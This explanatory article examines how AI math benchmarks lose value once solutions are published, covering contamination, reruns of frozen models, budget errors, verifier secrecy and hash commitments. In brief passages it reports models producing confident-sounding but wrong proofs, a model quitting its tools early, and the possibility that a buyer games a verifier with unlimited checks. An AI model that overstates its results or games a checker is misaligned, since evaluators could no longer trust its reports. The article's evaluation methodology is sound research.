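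The recorded date of a solution can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues read version histories and forum threads to find the earliest public solution to each problem, but they did not search exhaustively. They removed one problem from an earlier version of their benchmark because the answer was already in the literature.

Such mistakes are probably more common in large automated collections. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) collected conjectures from recent preprints and used a language model to label them as open. A second check with a stronger model rejected 337 of 2,261. The paper added this check because a review of 20 questions from another benchmark, arXivMath, had found that 30% were potentially answerable from earlier work. The risk should be lower for FrontierMath Erdős, since Bloom chose well-studied problems from a list he maintains.

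Even a correct publication date may come long after the solution existed. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the proof. If it is correct, OpenAI could train on it before it is published. The lineage filter covers this case for OpenAI's own models if the researchers know the solution exists.

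Human solutions can also circulate privately before they are announced. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with other mathematicians months before its announcement in November 2026. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, and there is no evidence that it reached any model's training data. But a filter based on the announcement date would not cover the months when the draft was circulating.

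### When a later model fails a solved problem

Epoch AI argues that the dropped conjectures keep some value because failures on them should still be informative. A later model's failure on a problem that an earlier one solved suggests that the later model is weaker at mathematics, since having seen the solution should make the problem easier. A success is ambiguous because the model may have either worked out the solution or remembered it.

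This makes the comparison lopsided. A later model's failures on the 17 dropped conjectures can show that it is worse than an earlier one, but its successes there earn no credit. Its results on the other 51 can show an improvement but not a decline, because the earlier runs solved none of them.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in tests of whether further training improves a model. Losses can appear only on problems the model already solves, and gains only on problems it does not. In one of its test sets, the model solved 8 of 60 competition problems, so the smallest detectable loss was one of those 8, or 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra has two official successes on FrontierMath Erdős, so its smallest detectable loss is 50%.

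A later model's failure on a problem is stronger evidence of a decline if the earlier model solved that problem reliably. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in six out of six and problem 126 in four out of four. A common correction for small samples adds one success and one failure to each count, which gives success rates of 7/8 and 5/6. At those rates, an equally capable later model would fail at least one of the two problems about 27% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence of a decline. It would fail both only about 2% of the time, so two failures would be fairly strong evidence.

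The other three conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved are less useful for this purpose. Every successful attempt at them cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. A later model that fails to resolve them within the official limit has done no worse than GPT-6 Astra.

A model may also fail because it stops early. In the OpenFrontiers test where the harness kept reopening the session, 41 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 50 closed-book attempts ended because the model had stopped using its tools. Its median attempt lasted 5 of the 180 minutes allowed. GPT-6.1-sol used all 180 minutes in 40 of its 50 attempts, so its failures are better evidence than Sonnet's that the problems were too hard for the model, at least within that time.

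The test conditions have to match too. When Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the harness used a cheaper model's prices. When GPT-6 Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining. Epoch AI corrected the scores afterwards, but could not correct for how the model had paced its work. A later model with an accurate budget display would face slightly different conditions, and might fail a problem for that reason.

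## What can still be repeated, and what cannot

Anyone who doubts an AI solution to an open problem can recheck the solution or ask a model to solve the problem again. Publishing the solution does not interfere with rechecking it. The effect of publication on a new attempt depends on which model is used and whether it can search the web.

| Repetition | What it can establish | After publication | What ends it |
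|---|---|---|---|
| Check the saved solution again | Whether the solution is correct | Still valid | Loss of the solution or the means of checking it |
| Run the same frozen model again | How reliably that model finds a solution | Still valid without web access | Withdrawal of the model |
| Run another model trained before the solution appeared | Whether other models could have found it | Still valid without web access | Withdrawal of the last such model |
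| Run a model trained after the solution appeared | Whether the model can produce a solution by any means | Success is ambiguous, since the model may remember the solution | Nothing, but the ambiguity remains |

### Checking a saved solution

To recheck a FrontierMath Erdős result, researchers need the Lean statement, the model's proof and the Comparator program, but not the model. They also need the right versions of Lean and its mathematical library, because a proof written for one version may not compile in another. Epoch AI expects that Lean still has bugs, though it thinks they will very rarely let a false proof through. If someone finds such a bug, researchers can recheck every saved proof with a corrected version of Lean.

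Publishing a solution helps because more people can check it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed a month later that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean had confirmed that the code was correct, but people had to compare it with the paper.

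Proofs without Lean code take longer to check. In early October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of them came with Lean code. The release contained 722 manuscripts, and the blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) counts three withdrawn since then, all without Lean proofs. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof at all while the company withholds it.

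### Running old models again

Researchers can't tell from a correct proof how often a model would find it, so they have to run the model again. A frozen model, which its developer no longer trains, can attempt a solved problem years later under the same conditions, as long as the harness keeps it off the web.

The developer usually decides how long an attempt can be repeated. If it withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, researchers can still study the old transcripts but cannot run the model again. Anyone who saved a copy of a downloadable model can keep running it. A copy downloaded before a solution existed also cannot have been trained on that solution, even if the developer never published a training cutoff.

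For now, researchers can probably repeat Epoch AI's runs of GPT-6 Astra, though perhaps only with a close relative of the original model. Epoch AI tested a version that preceded the public rollout described in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the released model may differ. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists the released model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026 on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. That date is before any of the benchmark's conjectures were solved. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis labels the older model deprecated but still tests it every 18 hours.

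After a problem has been solved, it can still be tested on other models whose training data ended before the solution appeared, even if the models were released later. These tests can show whether the first success depended on one particular model. Epoch AI ran them after GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem. But the supply of such models eventually stops growing, and then shrinks as developers withdraw them.

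### The FrontierMath Erdős runs

Epoch AI first tested five models: the pre-release GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic. Under the official limits of one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by resolving problems 74 and 126, and the other four models scored zero.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Adamczewski and Bloom report these attempts separately from the benchmark score, but the table combines them with the official run.

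| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success (working time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 (27 and 84 h) |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271 (5 to 19 h) |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247 and $249 (8 to 17 h) |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 (20 h) |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 (41 h) |

The 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. The computing for all attempts cost over $220,000. The 14 successful attempts account for about $4,600 of that, or 2%.

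Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, form such a set, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

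Problems 74 and 548 are about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. For problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, even if each of its finite parts were very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra showed that if the parts are close enough, the whole graph needs at most three colours.

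Problem 548 is a conjecture, posed in 1962, that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The short proof relies on counting the ways to list the graph's points in order and mark a later point that is joined to the first. If the graph has m lines, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. GPT-6 Astra proved that if some tree with k points is missing, this count is at most (k − 2)n!. It follows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2, which proves the conjecture.

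Problem 126 concerns the sums of all pairs taken from n different whole numbers. GPT-6 Astra proved that the number of primes dividing at least one of these sums grows at least as fast as √n. The best earlier bound, which Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934, grew only as fast as the logarithm of n. Problem 571 is to determine which rates of growth are possible for the number of lines in a graph that avoids a given pattern. Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five.

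Epoch AI said in September that it would keep testing new models. On 26 November, its list of posts on mathematics, *AI in math*, had no later article on the benchmark, and so no similar account of costs and repeated attempts for a newer model.

### Differences between problems and between attempts

GPT-6 Astra attempted 61 conjectures more than once and succeeded in 14 of those 192 attempts, or 7%. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would have had about a one in seven million chance of happening if every attempt had the same 7% chance of success. Differences between conjectures account for 82% of the variance in outcomes. If all the conjectures had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 31% by chance, because each had only a few attempts. These calculations use the published counts and ignore changes in budget and harness, but those changes are unlikely to explain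 a pattern this strong.

One attempt per conjecture is therefore a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. A second attempt at problem 74 would have revealed little new, whereas an attempt at a different conjecture might have revealed more. But a model can fail in a single attempt at a conjecture it is able to solve. Even at the success rates observed with the larger budgets, one attempt at each of problems 1, 548 and 571 would solve all three only 6% of the time and none of them 22% of the time. The true rates may be lower, since a conjecture that GPT-6 Astra rarely solves appears in the table only if one of the model's few attempts happened to succeed.

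For the same reason, the 172 failures do not show that the other 56 conjectures were out of reach. Each had about three attempts, and a model with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt fails three times in a row 30% of the time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported a similar gap on the original FrontierMath benchmark in 2025. The best single run solved 29% of the problems, but 57% had been solved at least once by some model. That comparison combines different models with repeated attempts, so repetition explains only part of the gap.

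The success rate also depends on the budget. Each of the ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, but with a $200 limit, GPT-6 Astra would have solved problem 74 in four of six attempts and problem 126 in two of four.

Epoch AI made these extra attempts only with GPT-6 Astra. The other four models each tried problems 74 and 126 once and failed, but a model that can solve a problem half the time would still fail a single attempt half the time. Giving each of the four models five more attempts at both problems would cost at most $12,000 and would show whether the ability was new with GPT-6 Astra. The published proofs would not affect the results, because all four models finished training before those proofs existed.

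### Repeated proofs and different arguments

When a model solves the same problem twice, it may find the same argument or a new one. Adamczewski and Bloom judged, after what they call a superficial first look, that the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. They found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. They warn that such judgements are subjective and will take time to settle.

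The arguments for problem 126 differ in strength as well as in method. One shows that the number of primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), another gives n^(1/3), and the third gives n^(1/2), the √n above. Any of them resolves the conjecture, so the benchmark counts them equally. A mathematician would much prefer the third, but a single attempt might have produced only the first.

Researchers can also use these proofs to interpret a later model's success. If a model trained after publication solves problem 126 with an argument unlike any of the published ones, that is some evidence that it did its own reasoning. A familiar argument is harder to interpret, because the model may have reproduced it from its training data or found it independently. GPT-6 Astra arrived at essentially the same disproof of problem 1 twice when no disproof had been published.

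### The budget error

Epoch AI's harness priced GPT-6 Astra's attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rates. GPT-6 Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so the attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572.

Epoch AI had saved the number of tokens in every attempt and recalculated the costs at the actual prices. An attempt that failed with more than $500 would also have failed if the harness had cut it off at $300, so those failures remained valid. So did the solutions to problems 74 and 126, which cost $218 and $247. Epoch AI only had to remove the $405 disproof of problem 1 from the score. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the same disproof would have fit within the budget, and the score would have been 4% instead of 3%.

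The correction could not undo the effect of the wrong budget display. If the model had known its money was running out, it might have dropped an unpromising approach or started writing its Lean proof sooner. Adamczewski and Bloom considered this acceptable because the alternative was to discard the run. But a clean rerun would have cost at most $20,400, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI spent in total. The further attempts suggest that a rerun would also have solved problems 74 and 126, but the outcome for problem 1 is harder to guess.

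Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each. But 65 attempts used $545 or more of computing, so the total must have been worth about $37,000.

Prices can also change after a test. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's current prices, while Epoch AI's recalculation had multiplied the costs by 1.8 to 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol's prices had probably fallen. A $300 limit therefore buys different amounts of work at different times, so researchers need the token counts to repeat an old test exactly.

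### Faults that need a fresh attempt

Saved records show what a model did, but not what it would have done under other conditions. Researchers can apply a lower spending limit to an old attempt by ignoring everything after the attempt reached that limit, as Epoch AI did, but a higher limit requires new attempts. If GPT-6 Astra had been cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness would have stopped Astra's attempts too early, and only new attempts could have shown what it would have done with the rest of the budget.

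Crashes cause the same difficulty. Some of GPT-6 Astra's further attempts ended in infrastructure failures before there was a verdict, and Adamczewski and Bloom left them out of the counts. This is fair if crashes are random, but attempts at hard problems tend to be longer and so have more time to crash. Leaving them out may therefore make the success rate look slightly too high.

A checker's mistakes can be partly corrected afterward. If Comparator wrongly rejected a correct proof, researchers could find the proof in the transcript and check it again. If it wrongly accepted a bad proof, they could stop counting it as a success, but the attempt would already have ended, and the model might have found a correct proof with the money it had left.

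An error in a problem's Lean statement is worse. Epoch AI had AI systems write 18 of the 68 statements. Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI warned in September that errors might remain. If one turned out to be wrong, a saved proof might still work for the corrected version after small changes, but every failed attempt would be uninformative because the models would have been working on a different problem.

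Until a solution is public, researchers can correct any of these faults by rerunning the test with any model. After that, they need a model trained before the solution appeared. If the developer has withdrawn the model they tested, they cannot correct the faults in its results.

### What to save before publication

Researchers should therefore save enough to recheck the solution, correct the score and repeat the attempt:

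- the exact problem statement, every submitted solution, and the checker with its software versions
- the full transcript of each attempt, including the budget and time the model believed it had left
- the harness, with its instructions, tools and any stored literature
- the exact version of the model, its training cutoff and the dates of the attempts, and a copy of the model itself if the developer allows downloads
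- the limits on money and time, the token counts, and the prices used to convert them
- all failed and interrupted attempts, with the reason each one ended

Researchers need to keep every detail of the harness, because they cannot know in advance which ones will matter. On OEIS Open, Adamczewski's earlier benchmark, neither the stored papers nor the more elaborate agent software that FrontierMath Erdős also uses improved accuracy over a basic set-up. But in the OpenFrontiers experiment, some models solved far more problems when the harness kept reopening their sessions.

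Epoch AI has published the code for running FrontierMath Erdős, and the benchmark's web page lists the model and date for each of Epoch AI's own solutions. OpenAI has released much less about its 372 solved problems. According to Hindustan Times, it published the model's reasoning for only ten of them. It gave its model about 4,000 problems but did not say which ones the model failed to solve.

Records of failed attempts are the easiest to lose, because few people publish them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven track AI attempts at Erdős problems. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of one to two per cent, with most of the successes on easier problems. A dated record of a failure from before a solution was published also gives later researchers a baseline. If the same model still fails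 without web access but succeeds with it, the published solution is the most likely reason.

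## Keeping problems, solutions and checkers private

A later model cannot learn an unpublished solution from the public web, so benchmark organisers can try to protect an item by hiding the problem statement, the solution, the verifier, or the record of what models have tried.

| What organisers hide | Who has to keep the secret | How it can still get out | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
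| Statement | The author, the organisers and the developer of every tested model | The model receives the statement during the test | The chance to judge the question in advance |
| Solution | The author, the referees and anyone else who knows it | A model finds it during a test, or somebody else publishes it | The mathematical result |
| Verifier | The benchmark's owner and any buyers | Somebody writes an equivalent program | The means of checking their own attempts |
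| Record of attempts | The organisers and the developer | Either of them releases a transcript | The number of failures |

### What a test reveals to the developer

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers. To test one, researchers have to send it the problem statement, and the developer's servers then hold both the statement and the model's reply, including any solution it finds.

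The First Proof project tests AI systems on questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that before the first round, the organisers tried out about 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They opted out of sharing their conversations for training, but they knew that Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep a conversation for longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep conversations that human reviewers had read for up to three years. Removing the link to the user doesn't protect a test item, because the mathematics stays in the text.

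For the second round, the organisers used zero data retention, which means the provider does not store what users send or what the model answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contributors tested their candidate problems on several models this way, through an intermediary, OpenRouter. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because OpenAI did not offer it on these terms, but it was one of the systems in the official test a month later. Unless the terms had changed by then, OpenAI could keep the ten problem statements and its model's answers. The exposure was short because the organisers published everything within two weeks of the start of testing.

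In a zero-retention agreement, the provider promises not to store the data it receives, but outsiders cannot check whether it keeps that promise. The agreement also does not bind people who learn the problem some other way, such as colleagues and referees.

Researchers can avoid sending a problem to a model's developer by running a downloadable model on computers the developer doesn't control. One of the five systems in First Proof's third round used Kimi K3 this way, but First Proof (2026) reports that every solution the system submitted contained major errors. For now, researchers who want to know the limits of the best models have to trust the companies that run those models to keep their problems private.

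### First Proof's first round

In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from fields including algebraic topology, spectral graph theory and numerical linear algebra. Each question had come up in the research of one of them and had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never been made public, online or in a talk. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and promised to reveal them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions on any AI system. Internet searches were allowed because there was no published answer to find.

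They did not control how people used the systems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and judged that at least five of the proofs, for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had at first counted question 2 as well, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after hearing from experts, and chose the best of a few attempts for some questions.

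The model was still in training at the time. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it could solve two of the questions when he first tried it and at least three more as training went on. The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The same article reports that the organisers tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct.

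Hiding the answers prevented models from copying them, but did not show how much of a proof was the model's own work. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases found it hard to tell how much the AI had done alone and how much mathematicians had guided it.

### The second round

For the second round, in spring 2026, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. They accepted only systems that relied on publicly available models, and required permission to publish the code, outputs and logs. They chose OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help.

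Contributors had to supply a complete proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. Before the test, they also wrote a statement about the proof's novelty, its strategy and the problem's difficulty. They promised not to work for AI companies from March to September, and not to discuss their problems with an AI system except under zero data retention. The organisers dropped two candidate problems because of the preliminary tests. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and an AI search found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. No model in these tests solved any of the ten problems they kept.

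Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that there were 39 submissions instead of 40 because a technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem. Two or three referees read each submission and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings were passes. Referees counted an error as minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the correction.

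Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that received a passing grade. For two others, the best solutions needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry, from Larry Guth of MIT.

Guth estimated that he spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on his proof. Another problem, about a heat equation with random noise, took a group of mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. The time a human needed was therefore a poor guide to which of these two problems would be harder for the AI systems. That time can also differ between human experts. The contributors of a problem in computability theory needed several days, but a referee thought that somebody who knew certain recent papers well could solve it in a few hours.

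An unpublished solution can closely resemble a published one. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide before its ends can be joined into a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof, he changed the setting so that a model could not simply apply his published theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while somebody who did not know it might work on it for years. His new proof was secret, but three systems solved the problem, all by translating his earlier proof. Several solutions repeated his terminology and even his labels without citing him.

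### The third round and the cost of secrecy

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. The systems were GPT-6 Astra, the Kimi K3 system, two harnesses from academic teams and one from Anthropic (*Third Batch*, 2026). Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial answer received zero for correctness. The scoring therefore favored withholding a wrong proof over submitting it for a mathematician to read.

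ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved seven and OpenAI's entry five. ProofCouncil's computing cost $1,888, down from $3,200 in the second round. GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, compared with $117 for OpenAI's earlier model in the second round. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

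By itself, the increase from seven to nine is weak evidence of progress. A system with a steady 80% chance of solving each problem would solve seven or fewer about a third of the time, and nine or more slightly over a third of the time. The two rounds also used different problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

Every First Proof problem has a known solution, so a failure cannot mean that the task was impossible, as it might in FrontierMath: Open Problems. First Proof can also include questions that call for ordinary written proofs, which a verifier could not check and which may be hard to state in Lean. However, a success cannot settle a question that no mathematician had answered, although a system may still find a new argument.

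The problems may also be too easy. Adamczewski and Bloom raised this concern in September, and the third round supports it, since at least one system solved each of its ten problems. The fourth round, which First Proof plans for January 2027, will need harder problems to separate the best systems.

The organisers also need a constant supply of questions, because they publish the solutions after each round and a model trained later can no longer take that test on equal terms. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, according to Abouzaid and colleagues. Grading also takes a lot of work. The 39 submissions in the second round required at least 78 referee reports, and testing one more system on the same ten problems would require at least 20 more.

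Researchers can still use the published problems and reports. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a run on the second-round problems with web search switched off. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the AI-written proofs and the referees' verdicts into a test of automatic proof graders. The researchers blocked the First Proof website and GitHub, where the reports are available, and checked which other sites the graders visited.

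### Epoch AI's choices for Open Problems

Epoch AI publishes the problem statements in FrontierMath: Open Problems but keeps the verifiers private. It sells verifier access to any buyer, and says OpenAI is the only one so far. The proceeds help pay the mathematicians who write the problems and verifiers. Anyone else can email a possible solution to Epoch AI, which runs the verifier on it.

A buyer can check as many candidate solutions as it likes, whereas other teams have to wait for a reply to each email. The buyer could also use the verifier's results to train a model. Abouzaid and colleagues note that automatically gradable answers, such as those in the original FrontierMath benchmark, are suited to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. For Open Problems, this would not reveal a known solution, because none exists. But a verifier can sometimes pass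 an answer that doesn't settle the general problem, and a buyer with unlimited checks might find one. Epoch AI reduces this risk by asking a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to its headline count.

Keeping a verifier private also has limited effect. According to Epoch AI, some verifiers do little more than check whether certain whole numbers solve an equation, which anyone with the problem statement could do. Others rely on specialised mathematical software and would be harder for outsiders to replace.

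Epoch AI publishes the Lean statements and harness for FrontierMath Erdős, and the checker, Comparator, is also public. Comparator's developers designed it to withstand deliberate cheating. For example, it compiles each submission in isolation. An AI company can study Comparator without learning how to get a false proof accepted, unless Comparator or Lean has a bug. Every team can also check its own work without asking or paying Epoch AI.

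On 27 June 2026, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts at Open Problems on its website. It still reports solutions and notable partial progress, but outsiders can no longer use the website to count the failures. Epoch AI gave no reason in its change-log entry. In July it said it was still testing new models, with four attempts per problem and up to one million tokens of output for each. First Proof publishes the logs of all its runs, including the failed ones. Publishing only the number of failed attempts at an open problem would help readers interpret a success without revealing any mathematics to later models.

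### Withholding a solution

When a system solves an open problem, the solver could keep the solution secret so that the problem stays useful as a test item. Benchmark organisers can rarely arrange this, because the solver is often an outsider. Barreto and Price solved the hypergraph problem on their own initiative. In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to another problem from the benchmark and credited three people and Claude. The solution was a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their places. Outsiders later solved several of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures too, and Epoch AI had no control over when they published their solutions.

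The solution is also more useful to mathematicians than the test item. They may want to build on it, and anyone who doesn't know about it may waste months on the same problem. A solver who waits to publish may lose the credit. Delaying a theorem protects nobody from harm, whereas people who find software flaws often delay publication so the maker can fix the flaws first. When an AI system solves one of Epoch AI's problems, Epoch AI informs the relevant mathematicians so they can help explain the solution.

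Even if one solver keeps a solution private, another may publish one. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems, including whether non-sofic groups exist, a central question in group theory. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's claim that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved in ordinary chat sessions that such groups exist. The announcement may have helped, since it revealed that the answer was yes. But if publicly available models can solve a problem, it can be solved again as soon as someone asks them the right question.

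Even if the solution stays secret, the item is not completely protected, because the developer's later models may have been trained on the transcript. Other people would also still list the problem as open, so a later solver might receive credit for a discovery that somebody had already made.

A short delay has fewer drawbacks. First Proof needed about five days to run four systems in the second round and four days to run five systems in the third, so an embargo of a few weeks would give organisers time to test existing models. They can also test these models after publication if they block web access, so the main benefit of a short embargo is that models can use live search during the test without finding the solution online. To protect the item for models not yet trained, the solver would have to delay publication for months or years, which is hard to justify when other mathematicians could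 be using the result.

### Proving a date without revealing the solution

A solver who agrees to an embargo can use a cryptographic commitment to reduce the risk of losing credit. The solver publishes a short code that depends on the solution but does not reveal it. Once the solver releases the solution, anyone can check that it matches the code, which shows that the solver already had it when the code was published.

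The code usually comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. For Lauren Ostrea's result H(7) = 17, SHA-256 turns the text "17" into a string that begins 4523540f. The text "18" gives one that begins 4ec9599f. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files that produce the same string.

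Publishing the string for "17" would still give the answer away. Anyone who knew that H(7) was below 100 could hash every number up to 100 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the solver can proceed as follows:

1. Write the full solution in a file and add 32 random characters, each chosen from 16 possibilities.
2. Compute the file's hash and keep the file secret.
3. Publish the hash somewhere that an independent party records the date.
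4. Release the file when the embargo ends, so that anyone can recompute the hash.

The random characters have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. The solver also cannot switch from 17 to 18 afterwards, because a different file would have a different hash.

The file should contain a full solution, not just the answer. Otherwise, someone who didn't know whether a conjecture was true could publish one commitment to "true" and another to "false", and later reveal only the correct one. For the hypergraph example, the file would need a hypergraph with 17 points and an argument that 18 points are impossible.

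A matching hash does not show that the solution is correct. *A Proof of the Third and Cubic Borwein Conjectures* (2026) comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes for its supporting files, and states that the list identifies the files but does not certify the reasoning. If the hashed file includes a Lean proof, others can check the solution once the solver releases the file.

A commitment also doesn't show that the solution stayed secret. If a solver publishes a hash of a solution in March and the solution itself in October, readers know that the solution existed by March, but not whether a developer received a copy in between.

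Commitments can be more useful for test results. In First Proof's first round, a team could have published a hash of its proofs before the organisers released the answers on 13 February. If the team then posted its proofs later, as OpenAI did on 14 February, the hash would have shown that it had finished them without seeing the official answers. The hash would not have shown how much help the model had received from people.

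## Where new unsolved problems come from, and how fast they are used up

Solvers rarely keep a solution secret to protect a benchmark, so organisers who want to keep testing with open problems have to replace the solved ones. Mathematicians have written down thousands of open problems, but most need a lot of work before anyone can use them as test items.

### The stock of open problems

OpenFrontiers has one of the largest collections of open problems, with 12,151 records from 62 sources, including workshop lists, conference proceedings and Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues did not remove duplicates, so there are fewer distinct problems than records. The sources describe 51% of the problems as open. Another 46% have no assessed status, mostly because they come from old workshop lists that nobody has kept up to date. Yao and colleagues copied these labels without checking them.

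Two benchmarks include only a small share of the problems considered for them. One team screened 1,061 Lean statements as possible open items for its own benchmark, verified 152 and kept 136. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website for FrontierMath Erdős.

Mathematicians also keep posing new problems. OpenFrontiers gives the year of origin for 3,389 records, of which 869 date from the 2010s (about 87 a year) and 878 from the 2020s so far (about 130 a year), though most records have no year and recent problems may be easier to find. But a new problem has no history of failed attempts. Problems in the lowest tier of FrontierMath: Open Problems must be at least ten years old, so a conjecture posed in 2026 cannot enter that tier until 2036.

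### Turning a problem into a test item

A large pool of unanswered questions can yield few test items. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Keeping only those that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had enough views and votes left 33,916. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then tried to answer each one. A second model judged whether the answer was likely to be right, and whether the question was clear, solvable by experts, and had an objective answer. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers selected 500.

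When somebody answers one of the 500, Nie and colleagues may replace it with one of the roughly 7,000 left over. But the reviewers chose the 500 first, so the rest may be weaker. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one could probably answer many of the questions it failed. Some questions may be unanswered only because few people cared about them. Others ask for the title of a science fiction book from part of its plot, which mostly tests how well a model can search.

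Checking the answers also takes work. Most of the questions have no verifier, so language models screen out answers that look wrong and people check the rest. The best model's answers passed the language models' screening for 15% of the questions, but passing does not mean an answer is correct.

Lean makes checking much easier, and AI systems can now write the Lean statements too. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* come from a Google DeepMind team, which started with 2,649 open conjectures in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The team had Gemini, Google's language model, choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, and used an agent based on Gemini to write them in Lean. Adamczewski used 492 of these without rechecking the translations.

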